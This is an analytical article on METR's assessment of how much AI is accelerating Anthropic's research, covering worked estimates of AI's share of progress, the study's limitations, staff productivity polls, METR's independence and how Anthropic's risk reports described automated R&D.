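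Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady pace. He thinks the internal scores rule this out. Those scores could also explain why Epoch AI's public index shows no second bend, although the index tracks the best models from all developers and METR studied only one company.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It could check this because it saw Anthropic's compute figures. If a company's training compute quadruples every year, it keeps improving the models by about the same number of points each year, so it can't explain why the total yearly gain has risen. The finding covers only training compute, so more experiment compute could still have helped researchers find better recipes.

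### From the acceleration to AI's share of progress

METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae, but considers this number very uncertain. The share of Anthropic's progress that AI accounts for is smaller. Set the earlier rate at 1 and the current rate at 1.9. The increase is 0.9, and 80% of it is 0.72. If AI contributed nothing to the earlier rate, then

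AI's share of current progress = 0.72 / 1.9 = 38%

The table repeats the calculation for the low and high ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3. It also shows the results if AI caused half of the acceleration or all of it.

| Current rate compared with earlier rate | AI caused 50% of the acceleration | AI caused 80% | AI caused 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12% | 18% | 23% |
| 1.9 | 24% | 38% | 47% |
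| 3 | 33% | 53% | 67% |

The assumption that AI contributed nothing before is probably slightly wrong, since researchers already used coding assistants in 2024 and 2025. If AI accounted for a tenth of the earlier rate, its current share would be 0.82/1.9, or 43%.

METR's figures also imply that Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its earlier rate without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). Todd estimated that Mythos Preview made progress only 1.2 times as fast. But METR had internal data and was estimating the effect of newer models, so Todd may still have been right about the spring.

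The 38% is for October 2026, and AI's share of the whole year's progress was probably lower. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. If AI's share of the acceleration rose evenly from 20% to 80% over the following year, while the pace stayed at 1.9, AI would have caused half of the acceleration on average, and 24% of the year's progress.

None of these figures measures recipe search separately. An agent that repairs a crashed training run contributes to the 38%, as does one that finds a better optimiser. Conventional numerical search hardly counts, because laboratories were already using it during the earlier period, so the rate of 1 includes most of its benefit. Anthropic's internal figures on algorithmic efficiency are more relevant, but on their own they would show only how much the recipes improved, not whether people, agents or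 search programs found the improvements.

The evidence on autonomous work suggests that people still lead the most important parts of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's reply, which ETV Bharat reproduces, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI's interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra suggested much the same.

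### Why the estimate may be too high

METR's list of the main limitations of its analysis includes reasons to think the earlier period was unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger. If Anthropic's normal pace were 25% higher than the pace METR measured for that period, the current rate would be 1.9/1.25, or about 1.5, times the normal one. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, its share of progress would fall from 38% to 27%. The public scores somewhat support this concern, because Anthropic was slightly below Epoch AI's trend before Mythos Preview.

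The choice of tasks could also exaggerate the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani, explains that METR's finding may hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, whereas "messy" tasks are harder to define and to practise. If skills that can be graded this way now improve 1.9 times as fast as before and all other skills improve at the old rate, an index that weights the two groups equally would show models improving 1.45 times as fast.

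The tests are becoming less useful as models approach the top scores. In Anthropic's August risk report, the best task-based tests of automated research had already saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two weeks after the assessment, METR published an update on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Saturation doesn't necessarily make the 1.9 too high. A test that every new model passes can hide progress, though an index that relies on a few remaining hard tests can jump when a model happens to do well on them.

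METR's 80% figure is harder to test than its 1.9 figure. Even if training compute is ruled out, other possible causes remain, such as hiring, better data and ideas that people would have had anyway. METR says it may have given too little weight to Anthropic's non-AI research progress. It could consider these causes because it saw headcount figures and records of who contributed what, but readers can't follow how it divided the credit.

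Most of the METR staff who worked on the project accept the estimate of about twice the earlier rate, but METR reports significant disagreement within the team. One reason for doubt is that progress normally becomes harder over time, so a sustained acceleration would require some other input to grow very quickly. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that the estimate merely reflects what the team expected to find.

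### Twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That is about twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The Indian Express describes the figure of 12 as an average, while Infobae gives it as the highest estimate. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into answering them.

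Even if the answers were accurate, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times as fast. With experiment compute fixed, Greenblatt's rule turns a twelvefold gain for researchers into

12^0.55 = 3.9

times as much research. That speeds up only the part of progress that comes from better methods. In the earlier growth-accounting example, better algorithms contributed 44% of progress and growth in training compute the other 56%. With those shares, overall progress becomes

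0.56 + 0.44 × 3.9 = 2.3

times as fast. METR's figures imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6. On the same assumptions, researchers would have to be about five times as productive to achieve this. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times, from his July note for METR, would speed up progress only 1.3 times. Claude had checked the mathematics in that note, but no second person had.

So the polls are consistent with METR's conclusion but don't confirm it. Staff could overstate their productivity by a factor of two and still be productive enough to explain METR's estimate. If they overstated it by a factor of five, AI would explain much less of the acceleration.

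### Why the estimate may be too low

An average over the past year can understate the current pace of progress. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. If Anthropic's pace had climbed steadily over the year from 1 to 2.8 times its earlier rate, the average would be only 1.9 times that rate. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would account for 51% of current progress.

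The AECI may also miss part of what models have gained. METR found evidence that real-world impact has sometimes grown faster than the index. This could happen if a small improvement makes a model reliable enough for people to give it a whole task instead of parts of one.

Progress could speed up further if agents take over more research tasks, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't compare it with the arguments that experiment compute will limit what extra research labour can achieve.

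Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz, extends Anthropic's figures on automation and projects that, if recent trends continue, Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and the research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This is a long projection from only six months of ratings, which Anthropic's own models made. The last tasks to be automated may also be the hardest.

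### METR's independence

METR is a non-profit that relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, reports that AI companies give METR model access and tokens, which it uses for research, engineering and evaluations. McCandlish says METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

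In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic to act as a check on it. He quotes an earlier METR disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some AI laboratory staff. He compares this with financial auditing, where such relationships would disqualify an accountant. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

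METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, so these ties are less worrying than if METR had endorsed a reassuring claim by the company. But a finding of rapid progress doesn't clearly hurt Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast. People who work on AI risk may also be inclined to expect acceleration, although METR's team had not expected it. The conflict of interest is therefore a reason to want a second assessment, but we can't tell from it which way METR might be wrong.

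In mid-October, while the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced that it had given METR regular access under a separate arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

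This access excludes model architecture, which is an important gap for questions about training recipes. The evaluators might learn that an agent had improved the network's design but be unable to examine the change. Reuters also reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators. Letting a regulator appoint them would remove that problem, though the regulator would still have to protect the companies' trade secrets.

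### What Anthropic's risk reports told the public

METR has also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in two public risk reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its own weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its first review, METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. Later evidence had made the conclusion more convincing, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that it had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

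Besides the weak staff survey, METR found that Anthropic's summary had wrongly counted one participant's unanswered question as a negative answer. METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR's findings in November fit this concern, since Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while people still led the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave its internal evidence out of the public version.

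In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

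The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a factor of 1.2 would also have been "not yet" a factor of 2, so readers couldn't tell that the company's estimate was so close to 2. Anthropic could have said it was close without revealing anything about its methods.

The factor also depends on whether it measures overall progress or research alone. METR's November figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. If 44% of progress comes from better methods, research would have to be about 2.4 times as fast to have that effect. A company could therefore truthfully report a factor below 2 for overall progress while its research was going more than twice as fast. These figures are for October, so they don't show that Anthropic's research was already going more than twice as fast in July.

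The August report was also somewhat out of date when it appeared. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it covered events only up to 15 July, and he considers a month a long delay at the current pace. Two of the three unreleased models in METR's assessment finished training after that date.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A model can cross such a threshold without being dangerous, since an early warning is meant to give a company time to prepare.

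Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, made a stronger claim in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic had told investors only that it might do so imminently. In his reply, McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but left the question of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold to the report that the company promised to publish on its own progress.
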